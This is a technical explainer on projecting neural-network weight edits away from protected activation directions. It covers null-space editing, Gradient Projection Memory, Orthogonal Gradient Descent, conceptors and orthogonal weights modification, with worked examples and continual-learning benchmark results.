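# Projecting Weight Edits Away from Protected Activations: Null-Space Editing, Gradient Projection and Smooth Spectral Masks

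## How a weight edit can leave chosen inputs unaffected

Null-space editing is a family of methods for changing a neural network's weights while keeping its response to selected inputs the same. A linear layer, the main building block of most networks, multiplies a vector of numbers, called its activation, by a matrix of weights. The activation differs from one token or image to the next. A weight edit is a second matrix that a developer adds to the weights. If the product of the edit and a particular activation is zero, the layer's output for that activation stays exactly the same, even if the output for other activations changes a great deal.

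### Why some behaviour should stay put

Most weight edits have side effects. In continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks one after another, it tends to lose accuracy on the early tasks as it learns the later ones. Correcting facts in a language model carries a similar risk. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how inserting a new fact disrupts existing ones, and how after many insertions in a row the model can stop writing coherent sentences.

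Merging two models is another kind of edit. In *CRANE*, Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026) wanted to give a coding assistant the planning ability of a sibling model trained for long reasoning. Adding a fraction of the difference between the two models' weights to the assistant may transfer that ability, but it can also damage the assistant's ability to produce the exact formats it needs to call software tools.

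*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, medical questions and general instructions can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect reasoning skill that a model gained through reinforcement learning, which later training on worked examples can overwrite. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead treats safety training as the edit and the model's general ability as the behaviour to protect.

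*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) points out that two older remedies, penalising changes to individual weights and replaying old data, both alter the loss that training minimises. Projection methods, such as the one in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021), store no old examples. They let any individual weight change, as long as the combined change to the weights has no component in a protected direction.

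### The condition Dx = 0

Write W for a layer's weight matrix and x for an activation. The layer computes Wx. After an edit D it computes

(W + D)x = Wx + Dx,

so its response to x is unchanged exactly when Dx = 0. Each entry of Dx is the dot product of one row of D with x. The condition therefore holds when every row of D is orthogonal to x, that is, at right angles to it. Neither W nor the purpose of the edit appears in the condition, which is why the same algebra serves for training, fact correction and merging.

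A developer usually has many inputs to protect. The first step is to run the model on a calibration set, which is a sample of those inputs, and record the activations that enter the layer. Stacking them as columns gives a matrix X, and the condition becomes DX = 0. (Some papers stack the activations as rows and write the same condition transposed.)

This protects more than the recorded activations. Any weighted sum of the columns has the form Xc, and D(Xc) = (DX)c = 0. The set of all such sums is the protected subspace, and a new input whose activation falls inside it gets the same protection although nobody sampled it. It also follows that the number of protected inputs matters less than the number of independent directions they occupy. A thousand activations pointing the same way use up one dimension. If the activations have d entries and the protected ones span r dimensions, then d − r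 dimensions remain in which an edit changes nothing for them. Those remaining directions form the null space. (In textbook terms it is the left null space of X, but the editing literature drops the "left".)

The standard way to find these directions is the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The diagonal of Σ holds the nonnegative singular values σ₁, σ₂, … in descending order. V describes how each activation combines the directions, and the condition on D does not involve it.

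The square of a singular value is the energy of its direction uᵢ, which is the sum of the squared components of all protected activations along uᵢ. The energies of all directions add up to the sum of the activations' squared lengths. If a direction has zero energy, no protected activation has a component along it, so it belongs to the null space.

In practice, most methods decompose XXᵀ rather than X. For AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues use activations for 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, which would make X very wide, while XXᵀ is a square matrix with only d rows and columns. Its eigenvectors are the same directions uᵢ, its eigenvalues are the energies, and its null space is identical. A program can also build XXᵀ one activation at a time, without storing the activations. These methods don't subtract the average activation first, as one would when computing a covariance, because the layer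 multiplies the whole activation, so the average needs protection too.

Now let U hold only the directions to protect. The matrix UUᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies in the protected subspace, and the projector

P = I − UUᵀ

removes that part and keeps the rest. The developer replaces D with DP. Because the columns of U are orthogonal and of length one, UᵀU = I, and so PU = U − U(UᵀU) = 0. Every x in the protected subspace is a combination of the columns of U, which gives DPx = 0 whatever D was.

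Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE-LoRA*, give this proof for a continual-learning method that trains small add-on matrices beside frozen weights. They note that it needs no penalty term and no approximation of the loss. They also note that the proof applies only to a single layer that receives the same x as before, and that an edit to an earlier layer may change x.

Methods impose the constraint at different stages. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) projects every training step. AlphaEdit solves directly for the best edit of the form DP. *Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) builds the edit from unprotected directions, so there is nothing to remove. The algebra is the same in all these cases, since a sum of projected steps is itself a projected edit.

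### A worked example

In a layer with two inputs and one output, an edit is a single row of two numbers. The only activation to protect in this example is (3, 4). Its length, and therefore its singular value, is 5. Its energy is 25, and its unit direction is u = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose the developer proposes the edit row (1, 0). On the protected activation this row gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3, so without protection the layer's output would shift by 3. The projection takes two steps:

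1. The component of the row along u is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. As a vector, this component is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48).
2. Subtracting it from the row leaves (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48).

On (3, 4) the new row gives 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, as intended.

Projection can weaken the edit's effect on other inputs. If the edit was meant to raise the output for the activation (1, 0) by 1, the projected row raises it by only 0.64, because (1, 0) overlaps with the protected direction and projection removes the part of the edit that acted through that overlap. The edit keeps its full effect on activations at right angles to (3, 4). On (4, −3), for example, the original row gives 4 and the projected row gives 2.56 + 1.44 = 4.

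A developer can restore the lost effect by enlarging the edit. Dividing the projected row by 0.64 gives (1, −0.75), which still produces 0 on (3, 4) and produces the full 1 on (1, 0). But this row is a quarter longer than the original, and it shifts the output for (0, 1) by −0.75, where the original row shifted it by 0. The closer a target activation lies to the protected subspace, the larger the edit has to be, and if the target lies inside the subspace, no edit that leaves the subspace unaffected can change the target's output.

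In two dimensions, protecting a second activation that is not a multiple of the first would make P zero, because the two would span the whole space. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but Yoo and colleagues observe that protecting every direction still leaves the new task no input to work with. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on five groups of classes in turn and varied the number of protected directions. As the average number per layer rose from 90 to 517, forgetting of the earlier groups fell from 7.41 to 3.50 percentage points. Final accuracy over all the classes peaked at 79.09% with 211 directions and fell to 78.30% at 517.

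### Why an exact null space is rare

Unlike the example, measured activations hardly ever have a direction with no energy at all. A language model produces an activation for every token, so a calibration set usually supplies far more columns than the layer has dimensions, and a little noise in each column is enough to put some energy in every direction. Wang and colleagues call it "unrealistic to guarantee" that any singular value is zero. In fact editing, according to *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), the matrix of stored-fact activations typically has full rank. Its true null space then contains only the zero vector, so a developer who required DX = 0 could make no edit.

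Suppose we replace (3, 4) in the example with two nearby protected activations, (3.08, 3.94) and (2.92, 4.06). They point in slightly different directions, so together they span the whole plane and leave no exact null space. But their energy is 50 along u = (0.6, 0.8) and only 0.02 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The usual solution is to treat the smaller energy as zero and protect only u. The projected row (0.64, −0.48) then shifts the two outputs by 0.08 and −0.08, whereas the unprojected row would shift them by 3.08 and 2.92.

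The weak direction serves here as an approximate null space, and the small remaining shifts are leakage, the change that an edit still causes in the layer's outputs on protected inputs. The decomposition shows where leakage comes from. Zhu and colleagues write its total square as

‖DX‖² = σ₁²‖Du₁‖² + σ₂²‖Du₂‖² + …

Each term is the energy of a direction times the squared size of the edit along it. In the example, only the second term remains after the projection. It equals 0.02 × 0.64 = 0.0128, which matches 0.08² + 0.08².

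So keeping leakage small requires a moderate edit in the weak directions as well as low energy, and projection pushes the edit into those directions. Pham and colleagues guarantee that, for a single input, the output changes by at most the largest unprotected singular value times the size of the edit. They use weight decay, a standard training technique that favours smaller weights, to limit the size of the edit.

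For their Null-Basis LoRA method, Fang and colleagues measured the size of the approximate null space in Qwen2.5-3B, a language model trained to solve mathematics problems. They protected the strongest directions, which together held 99% of the energy, and counted the rest as free. At the input to the attention layers, an average of 702 of 2,048 dimensions were free. The number fell from 1,378 in the first layer to 393 in the deepest layer they list. For the second matrix of the feed-forward blocks, the average was 4,960 of 11,008.

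That is a lot of space, but a typical activation still has 1% of its energy outside the protected subspace. Because energy is length squared, the part outside is about a tenth as long as the whole activation.

No natural cutoff separates protected directions from free ones, and the methods set it differently. Saha and colleagues protect the smallest set of directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy. Wang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its energy is at most a fixed multiple of the weakest direction's. With a multiple of 50, the free directions held less than 5% of the energy in every layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. AlphaEdit uses an absolute threshold, protecting any direction whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.01.

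A calibration set is also only a sample, and an activation from outside it may have a sizeable component in a direction that looked empty. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes the projector in fact editing as approximate partly because it is computed from a finite set of stored facts, while the model holds others. Larger samples help up to a point. In the Qwen experiments, Fang and colleagues compared null spaces estimated from small numbers of examples with one estimated from 4,096, and for most layers the match improved little beyond 512. All the examples were mathematics problems, so this result may not hold for other kinds of input.

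### Protection weights

A cutoff sorts directions into two classes. A direction just above it loses the whole of the edit and one just below it loses nothing, although their energies may be nearly equal. The alternative is to reduce the edit by degrees. One notation covers both. Give each direction uᵢ a protection weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and replace D with

D − D U diag(w) Uᵀ,

where U now holds all the directions and diag(w) is the diagonal matrix of their weights. The fraction 1 − wᵢ of the edit survives along uᵢ. Hard truncation is the case in which every weight is 0 or 1, and the formula then reduces to DP. A smooth mask lets the weight rise continuously with the singular value, so that strong directions lose nearly all of the edit and weak ones keep nearly all of it. Zhu and colleagues use a mask of this kind in CRANE.

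In the original example, with (3, 4) as the only protected activation, the weight on u has these effects:

| Protection weight on u | Edit row | Change on (3, 4) | Change on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.82, −0.24) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | (0.676, −0.432) | 0.3 | 0.676 |
| 1 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 | 0.64 |

Raising the protection from 0.9 to 1 removes the remaining leakage and only slightly reduces the edit's effect on (1, 0) further. So for a single strong direction, there is little reason to use less than full protection. The choice matters more when a layer has hundreds of directions with moderate energy, because the small losses add up.

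Applying the projector P twice gives the same result as applying it once, so a training program can project the accumulated edit after every step without harm. A mask with partial weights removes more each time it is applied. A weight of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the edit along its direction after one application and a hundredth after two, so a program that kept reapplying the mask to the accumulated edit would eventually remove almost everything along that direction.

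## Gradient Projection Memory: training new tasks outside the directions old tasks use

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks as a network learns new ones. Ordinary training allows it because each step is computed from a small batch of current examples, without accounting for earlier tasks. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After a small network had learned the five versions in turn, its accuracy on the first was 60.6%. The same network reached 93.2% on that version when it also kept training on the earlier data, so it had enough capacity for all five tasks and the loss came from learning them in sequence.

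Saha and colleagues' Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) applies the projector P to every training step. After each task, it records the directions that the task's activations occupy. During later tasks, it removes the part of each step that lies along those directions.

### Why training steps point along the inputs

GPM rests on a property of gradients in a linear layer. Take a layer with weights W, an input x and a target y, and let the loss be half the squared error:

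L = ½‖Wx − y‖².

Write δ = Wx − y for the error vector. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the input entry xⱼ and contributes only to output i. A small increase in that weight raises output i by xⱼ times the increase, and so changes the loss by δᵢxⱼ times the increase. Collecting these rates for all the weights gives the gradient

∇L = δxᵀ.

Row i of this matrix is δᵢxᵀ. Training subtracts a multiple of the gradient from W, so every row of the weight edit is a multiple of the input, whatever the target was.

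Inside a deep network, x is the activation entering the layer, and δ is the error that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, delivers to the layer's output. Nonlinear units and other loss functions change δ but leave the form δxᵀ as it is. For a batch of n examples the losses add up, and so do the gradients:

∇L = δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ.

Each row is now a weighted sum of the n activations, which means that it lies in their span.

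A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input and multiplies the same weights by each patch. To apply Gradient Projection Memory to such a layer, we first flatten each patch into a vector, which turns the convolution into an ordinary matrix multiplication with the patches as activations. The gradient for the filters then lies in the span of the patches. For a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels, each patch has 576 numbers, and a single image supplies many patches.

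The formula shows how forgetting arises within a layer. A training step on a new activation x′ adds −ηδx′ᵀ to the weights, where η is the learning rate. This shifts the layer's output on an old activation x by −ηδ(x′ᵀx), which is zero when the two activations are orthogonal and larger the more they overlap. The projector P changes the step to −ηδ(Px′)ᵀ, so the layer trains as though x′ had no component in the protected subspace.

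### The algorithm

GPM runs separately in each layer:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
2. Run a small random sample of that task's training images through the finished network, and stack the activations entering the layer as the columns of a matrix R. This sample is the calibration set.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of R. Keep the fewest leading directions whose energies add up to at least a chosen share ε of the total, and store them as the columns of a matrix M.
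4. During the next task, compute the gradient G at each step as usual, but replace it with G − GMMᵀ before changing the weights.
5. When that task ends, collect its activations in a new matrix R, and subtract the part that the stored directions already cover: R̂ = R − MMᵀR.
6. Decompose R̂ and add its strongest directions to M until old and new directions together hold the share ε of R's energy. Then return to step 4 for the next task.

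Because step 5 removes everything along the stored directions, the new ones are automatically at right angles to them. The rule in step 6 is

‖MMᵀR‖² + σ̂₁² + … + σ̂ₖ² ≥ ε‖R‖²,

where the σ̂ are the singular values of R̂ and k is the smallest number that satisfies the inequality. Suppose a new task's activations have a total energy of 100, and the stored directions already hold 90 of it. With ε = 0.97, the program adds directions until they contribute another 7. Had the stored directions held 98, it would have added none.

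Saha and colleagues chose ε by dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they sampled 125 images per task and raised ε by 0.003 with each task, from 0.97 for the first to 0.997 for the tenth. Projection doesn't cover bias terms or the parameters of normalisation layers, so they used networks without biases and fixed the normalisation parameters after the first task. In most experiments, each task had its own final classifier, which they trained without constraint.

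### Storing gradients or a covariance matrix instead

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD), the earlier method of Farajtabar and colleagues, works with all the network's weights at once. For an old example, the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the weights is the direction that changes the score fastest, and a small step at right angles to it leaves the score nearly unchanged. OGD stores this gradient for a sample of old examples, 200 per task in the digit experiments. It makes the stored vectors orthogonal to one another with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its components along the earlier ones. During later tasks, it subtracts from each new gradient its components along the stored vectors.

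OGD stores gradients of f rather than gradients of the loss. The loss gradient is close to zero for an example that the network already classifies well, so it would provide little information about what to protect. OGD also has no energy cutoff. It fully protects every stored gradient, and the only control is how many to store.

A stored gradient becomes inaccurate as training moves the weights away from the values at which it was computed. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates make OGD worse for this reason. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that OGD resists forgetting in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which these gradients stay constant throughout training. GPM does not need that assumption for a single layer, because an edit D that satisfies Dx = 0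 leaves the layer's output for input x unchanged, however large the edit is.

OGD also needs a lot of memory, because each stored vector has as many entries as the network has weights. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls this kind of storage prohibitive for deep networks. Storing 200 gradients for each of ten tasks, on a network of about 100,000 weights, takes about 200 million numbers, while GPM needs at most 0.63 million for the same network. On ten pixel-shuffled digit tasks, Saha and colleagues found that GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD, trained in a total of 245 seconds compared with 1,658, and reached an average accuracy of 93.91% compared with 82.56%.

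Adam-NSCL, which Wang and colleagues published in the same year as GPM, stores a d × d matrix C for each layer with d-dimensional activations. C is the average of xxᵀ over all the training data so far, or XXᵀ divided by the number of activations. After a task with n new examples, the program updates it as a weighted average,

C ← (N/(N + n)) C + (n/(N + n)) C_new,

where N counts the earlier examples. The storage never grows, and the program decomposes C afresh after every task. Its cutoff is a multiple a of the smallest eigenvalue, with a = 10 or 30 in the main experiments. The share of energy left in the free directions is therefore a result to check afterwards, whereas GPM fixes it in advance.

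When the data is pooled, a task with few examples has little weight in C, so directions that only this task uses may look weak. GPM instead applies its threshold share to each task separately and never drops a stored direction.

| Method | What it stores | Size | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Gradient Descent | Gradients of the correct-class score | One number per network weight for each gradient; grows with every task | None |
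| Gradient Projection Memory | Activation directions for each layer | Grows up to d × d per layer | Fewest directions that hold the share ε of a task's energy |
| Adam-NSCL | Average of xxᵀ for each layer | d × d per layer from the start | Free if the eigenvalue is at most a times the smallest |

Adam-NSCL uses Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. This scaling can turn a projected gradient back towards the protected directions, so Adam-NSCL projects Adam's output instead of the gradient that goes into it. AlphaEdit, the fact-editing method, cites Adam-NSCL as the source of its projection.

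A small enough descent step along the projected gradient still reduces the new task's loss, unless the projection is zero. This is because the dot product of a gradient with its projection equals the squared length of the projection.

### Average accuracy and backward transfer

Papers on continual learning usually report two numbers. Let A(t, i) be the accuracy on task i just after the network has finished training on task t, with T tasks in all. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end:

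ACC = (1/T) Σ A(T, i), for i from 1 to T.

Backward transfer, which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, is the mean change in accuracy since the network first learned each task:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [A(T, i) − A(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1.

A backward transfer of −5 points means that accuracy on earlier tasks has fallen by five points on average. A network that learned the tasks poorly can still score zero, because it has little to forget. Poor learning shows up as a low average accuracy immediately after each task is learned, which equals ACC − ((T − 1)/T) × BWT.

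For their main tests, Saha and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a five-layer network on them. They split miniImageNet, which has larger photographs, into 20 tasks of five classes and used a reduced version of ResNet-18. At test time the network knew which task an image came from, so it only had to choose among that task's classes. They compared GPM with several other methods, three of which appear in the table below. Elastic Weight Consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, HAT learns masks that reserve units for particular tasks, and experience replay mixes stored old examples into training. Joint training on all the tasks at once served as an upper reference. The averages over five runs were:

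| Method | CIFAR-100: ACC | CIFAR-100: BWT | miniImageNet: ACC | miniImageNet: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Projection Memory | 72.48% | 0 | 60.41% | 0 |
| HAT | 72.06% | 0 | 59.78% | −3 |
| Experience replay | 71.73% | −6 | 58.94% | −7 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 68.80% | −2 | 52.01% | −12 |
| Joint training | 79.58% | – | 69.46% | – |

GPM is more accurate than HAT by only about one standard deviation on either dataset. Its clearer advantage is that it was the only sequential method in the table that didn't forget on miniImageNet.

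Wang and colleagues tested Adam-NSCL with a full ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 it reached 73.77% accuracy with a backward transfer of −1.6 points over ten tasks, and 75.95% with −3.66 over 20 tasks. Instead of miniImageNet they used TinyImageNet, a similar dataset with 200 classes, where it reached 58.28% with −6.05 over 25 tasks. Because the networks differ, these figures don't show which of the two methods is better.

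### What later tasks lose

Every task adds to the protected subspace and leaves less room for the next. Saha and colleagues counted the stored directions in one CIFAR-100 run:

| Layer | Dimensions | Protected after task 1 | Protected after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 48 | 7 | 22 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 125 | 417 |
| Convolution 3 | 512 | 197 | 473 |
| Fully connected 1 | 1,024 | 80 | 769 |
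| Fully connected 2 | 2,048 | 98 | 1,012 |

The third convolutional layer had only 39 free dimensions left at the end. In the shuffled-digits experiment, which used a much smaller network, old tasks had taken up all 100 of the second layer's dimensions after six of the ten tasks. From then on, that layer's projector was zero, so its weights could not change.

The space fills more slowly when tasks have more in common, because similar tasks reuse stored directions. In the CIFAR-100 run, the first convolutional layer needed no new directions after the third, sixth or seventh task. In another experiment, the five tasks were separate datasets, including house numbers, clothing and photographs, and together they used 78% of the space. Saha and colleagues accept that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of such tasks this way.

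In the results table, GPM's accuracy was 7.1 points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and 9.1 points below it on miniImageNet, although average forgetting was zero. The gap must therefore come from how well the network initially learned each task. It is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost to projection, because joint training also lets tasks benefit from one another's data, which accounts for part of the gap.

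In a small experiment, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*) found a more extreme case. They split the handwritten digits into five tasks and trained on each for two passes over its data. With OGD, final accuracy was 99.9% on the first task but only 42.7% on the fifth, compared with 91.0% on the fifth for plain training with no protection.

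The cutoff lets a developer trade accuracy on old tasks against accuracy on new ones. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the free space by raising a from 10 to 50 on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, backward transfer worsened from −1.6 to −2.98 points, but average accuracy rose from 73.77% to 75.03% because the later tasks gained more than the earlier ones lost. On TinyImageNet, the same change worsened backward transfer from −6.05 to −11.57, and accuracy peaked at 59.1% with a = 20 before falling to 57.14% at a = 50. In GPM's CIFAR-100 tests, by contrast, a stricter ε improved both measures. The best cutoff therefore depends on the network and the tasks, and several later methods relax the constraint instead of changing the cutoff.

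### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Pham and colleagues recently reran GPM's two main tests with five random seeds and roughly confirmed its original accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 71.63% and backward transfer was −0.28 points. On miniImageNet, accuracy was 63.56%, higher than in 2021, but backward transfer averaged −1.39 points and ranged from −0.25 to −3.54 across the seeds. Their own method, which builds the edit from the weak directions, was about as accurate as GPM, at 72.46% and 63.72%, with no forgetting on average. Similar accuracy is expected because both methods impose the same constraint. Methods that relax the constraint did better on CIFAR-100, reaching about 75 to 76%.

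GPM forgot more when tested on a more modern network. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, reran it with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, average accuracy immediately after learning was 86.77%, far above the 2021 figure, but it fell to 76.79% by the end. With 20 tasks it fell from 88.08% to 69.95%, a backward transfer of −18.14 points. Adam-NSCL lost about 9 points with ten tasks and about 14 with 20.

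Peng and colleagues trace this to the alignment between training steps and the directions in weight space to which the old tasks are most sensitive. On their measure of this alignment, a random change scores 1, plain training scored about 1,000, and gradient projection still scored about 100. They argue that projection deals with the activations entering a layer but ignores the errors that flow back to its output, so they also project on the output side. If Q removes the output directions that matter most to old tasks, the edit D becomes QDP, and any remaining leakage falls where the old tasks are less sensitive to it.

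To test this, they first added a regulariser that helps the network learn new tasks. With it, GPM reached 77.56% accuracy after all 20 tasks, with a backward transfer of −14.89. Projecting on both sides raised final accuracy to 89.75% and cut forgetting to 0.35 points, but lowered accuracy immediately after learning each task by about two points. This is good evidence that the near-zero forgetting in the 2021 experiments does not carry over to every network, and that input-side projection alone may leave considerable damage to old tasks.

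GPM's accuracy also depends heavily on whether the network is given the task each image belongs to. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented 19 continual-learning methods in one code library. GPM reached 74.43% on CIFAR-100 with task identity given, but 13.40% when the network had to classify images among all 100 classes and saw each training image only once. The single pass explains much of that drop. Other methods that trained a network from scratch also did badly, and the best of them, which replays stored images, reached 24.71%. Methods that started from a large pretrained network mostly scored between 70 and 90%.

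RanPAC, the strongest pretrained method on CIFAR-100, did worse than GPM in a test that mixed unrelated classes from five datasets within each task. RanPAC scored 58.02% and GPM scored 62.51%, while several replay methods exceeded 80%. Saha and colleagues had already seen replay outperform GPM in 2021, when GPM learned the ten digits one at a time and reached 70.67%, compared with 81.80% for a method that generates old examples and replays them. They concluded that some replay is probably unavoidable when task identity is missing.

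Some recent methods use gradient projection as a component. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) keeps GPM's update rule, with ε = 0.95, but applies it to gradients instead of activations. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) brings GPM to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) works with pretrained models that connect images with text, and looks for free directions in the weights instead of in stored activations.

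## Partial protection in continual learning: orthogonal weights modification, conceptors and scaled gradient projection

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) removes the entire component of a training step along each stored direction. Two older methods, conceptor-aided backpropagation (2017) and orthogonal weights modification (2018), remove all but a small part of it. Partial protection therefore predates the hard energy cutoffs of 2021, and a 2023 modification of GPM reintroduced it.

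### Conceptors

Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 as a way to load several patterns into one recurrent network. He and Jaeger (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors*, adapted them to ordinary feed-forward networks. A conceptor is a square matrix C that reproduces a set of activations as well as it can while staying small. It minimises

E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where E stands for the average over the activations. The number α is called the aperture. A larger aperture makes the second term cheaper, so C can grow closer to the identity matrix, which reproduces every activation perfectly. If S is the average of xxᵀ, the solution is

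C = S(S + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

C has the same eigenvectors as S, so we can work out its effect one direction at a time. Let e be the average energy along a direction, which is its energy divided by the number of activations, and let w be the factor by which C scales that direction. The cost is then (1 − w)²e + α⁻²w², and setting its derivative to zero gives

w = e/(e + α⁻²).

The protection weight w is close to 1 where the average energy is far above α⁻², one half where the two are equal, and close to 0 where the energy is far below. This is why He and Jaeger call C a "soft projection matrix". With an aperture of 4, a direction with an average energy of 1 gets a weight of 0.94, and one with an average energy of 0.01 gets 0.14. With an aperture of 9, the weights rise to 0.99 and 0.45.

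Conceptors can be combined with operations that follow many of the laws of Boolean logic:

- NOT C is I − C. It turns each weight w into 1 − w and describes the space that is still free.
- C₁ OR C₂ is the conceptor of S₁ + S₂, so the energies of the two sets of activations add up along each direction.
- C₁ AND C₂ is NOT (NOT C₁ OR NOT C₂). It describes the space that both sets use.

Suppose two tasks each give the same direction a weight of 0.5. Each task then has energy α⁻² in that direction, so OR gives it a weight of 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, and AND gives it a weight of about 0.33.

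He and Jaeger measure how full a layer is by the mean of all the weights, which they call the quota. The quota serves the same purpose as GPM's count of stored directions, except that a half-protected direction counts as half.

Conceptor-aided backpropagation works as follows in each layer:

1. Start with C = 0 and train on the first task as usual.
2. Run a batch of that task's examples through the finished network, compute the conceptor of the activations entering the layer, and merge it into C with OR.
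3. During the next task, replace each gradient G with G(I − C). Add a penalty on the change in the weights since the previous task.
4. Return to step 2 when the task ends.

Each activation includes an extra entry fixed at 1, which represents the bias, so the conceptor protects biases as well as weights.

The penalty in step 3 matters more here than in ordinary training. Every weight w is below 1, so some of the gradient remains in every direction. Scaling the gradient by 1 − w acts like a smaller learning rate along that direction, and enough small steps can still add up to a large edit. The penalty is not scaled, so where protection is strong, it outweighs the remaining gradient and limits the edit.

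He and Jaeger tested the method on handwritten digits. In the first experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 800 units learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, and was tested on telling all ten apart. It reached 94.91% accuracy. The best earlier method, Incremental Moment Matching, had reached 94.12% with a second hidden layer, and Elastic Weight Consolidation had reached 52.72%. In the second experiment, a network with 100 hidden units learned ten pixel-shuffled versions of the full digit set and averaged 95.2% accuracy after learning all ten.

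The two-part test was harder for conceptors because the digits 0 to 4 use nearly the same pixel directions as 5 to 9. On a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical up to a scale factor), the overlap between the two conceptors was about 0.95, compared with about 0.3 for original and shuffled digits. Overlap also grew as the shuffled tasks accumulated. The second task raised the input layer's quota by 0.1, but the tenth by only 0.03, because most of what it needed was already in use.

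### Orthogonal weights modification

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, set out to compute a true orthogonal projector. Their method, orthogonal weights modification (OWM), stacks the earlier activations as the columns of a matrix A and projects each weight change with

P = I − A(AᵀA + aI)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where a is a small positive constant. If a were zero and the columns were independent, P would remove the span of the earlier activations completely. But AᵀA has no inverse when the columns depend on one another, which always happens once there are more activations than dimensions. Adding aI makes the inverse exist and keeps the calculation stable. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning*, describe the constant as a protection against noise.

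The constant also turns P into a smooth mask. With a single column x, the formula becomes P = I − xxᵀ/(‖x‖² + a), which gives x a protection weight of ‖x‖²/(‖x‖² + a). For the activation (3, 4) and a = 1, the weight is 25/26, or 0.96. An activation a tenth as long has an energy of 0.25 and a weight of 0.2. With many columns, each direction's weight has the same form as a conceptor's but depends on the total energy instead of the average.

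OWM does not store A. It updates P after each batch from the batch's mean activation x̄. In the form that Shen and colleagues give, P starts as the identity matrix and the update is

P ← P − (Px̄)(Px̄)ᵀ/(a + x̄ᵀPx̄).

With a = 1, presenting (3, 4) once leaves 1/26 of any later step along that direction. Presenting it again leaves 1/51, because the total energy has doubled to 50. Using the total energy rather than the average makes a large difference over a long run. A direction with an average energy of 0.01 accumulates an energy of 10 over 1,000 batches, so OWM removes 91% of any later step along it. A conceptor with an aperture of 1 would remove about 1%. This may help explain why Zeng and colleagues found that OWM protected earlier tasks much better than conceptor-aided backpropagation.

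In their main tests, Zeng and colleagues used a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features and trained one layer on top of it, one class at a time. They compared OWM with unprotected training in the same order and with training on all the classes together:

| Images | Classes | All classes together | One at a time with OWM | One at a time, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 78.31% | 75.24% | 4.27% |
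| Handwritten Chinese characters | 3,755 | 97.46% | 93.46% | 35.86% |

People recognise about 96% of the same kind of handwritten characters. OWM also worked for characters new to the feature network. When Zeng and colleagues trained that network on only 500 characters, the layer on top learned the other 3,255 with nearly 80% accuracy. About ten examples of each character were enough to nearly match the best result.

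In another experiment, the network learned to judge 40 attributes of celebrity faces, such as gender and whether the person is smiling, one after another with a single output. Projection alone cannot do this because the faces are the same for every attribute, so after the first attribute the protected subspace already contains the activations needed to learn the second. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a layer that multiplies the features by a different random signal for each attribute, so that the activations point in new directions. Accuracy came very close to that of a network with 40 separate outputs.

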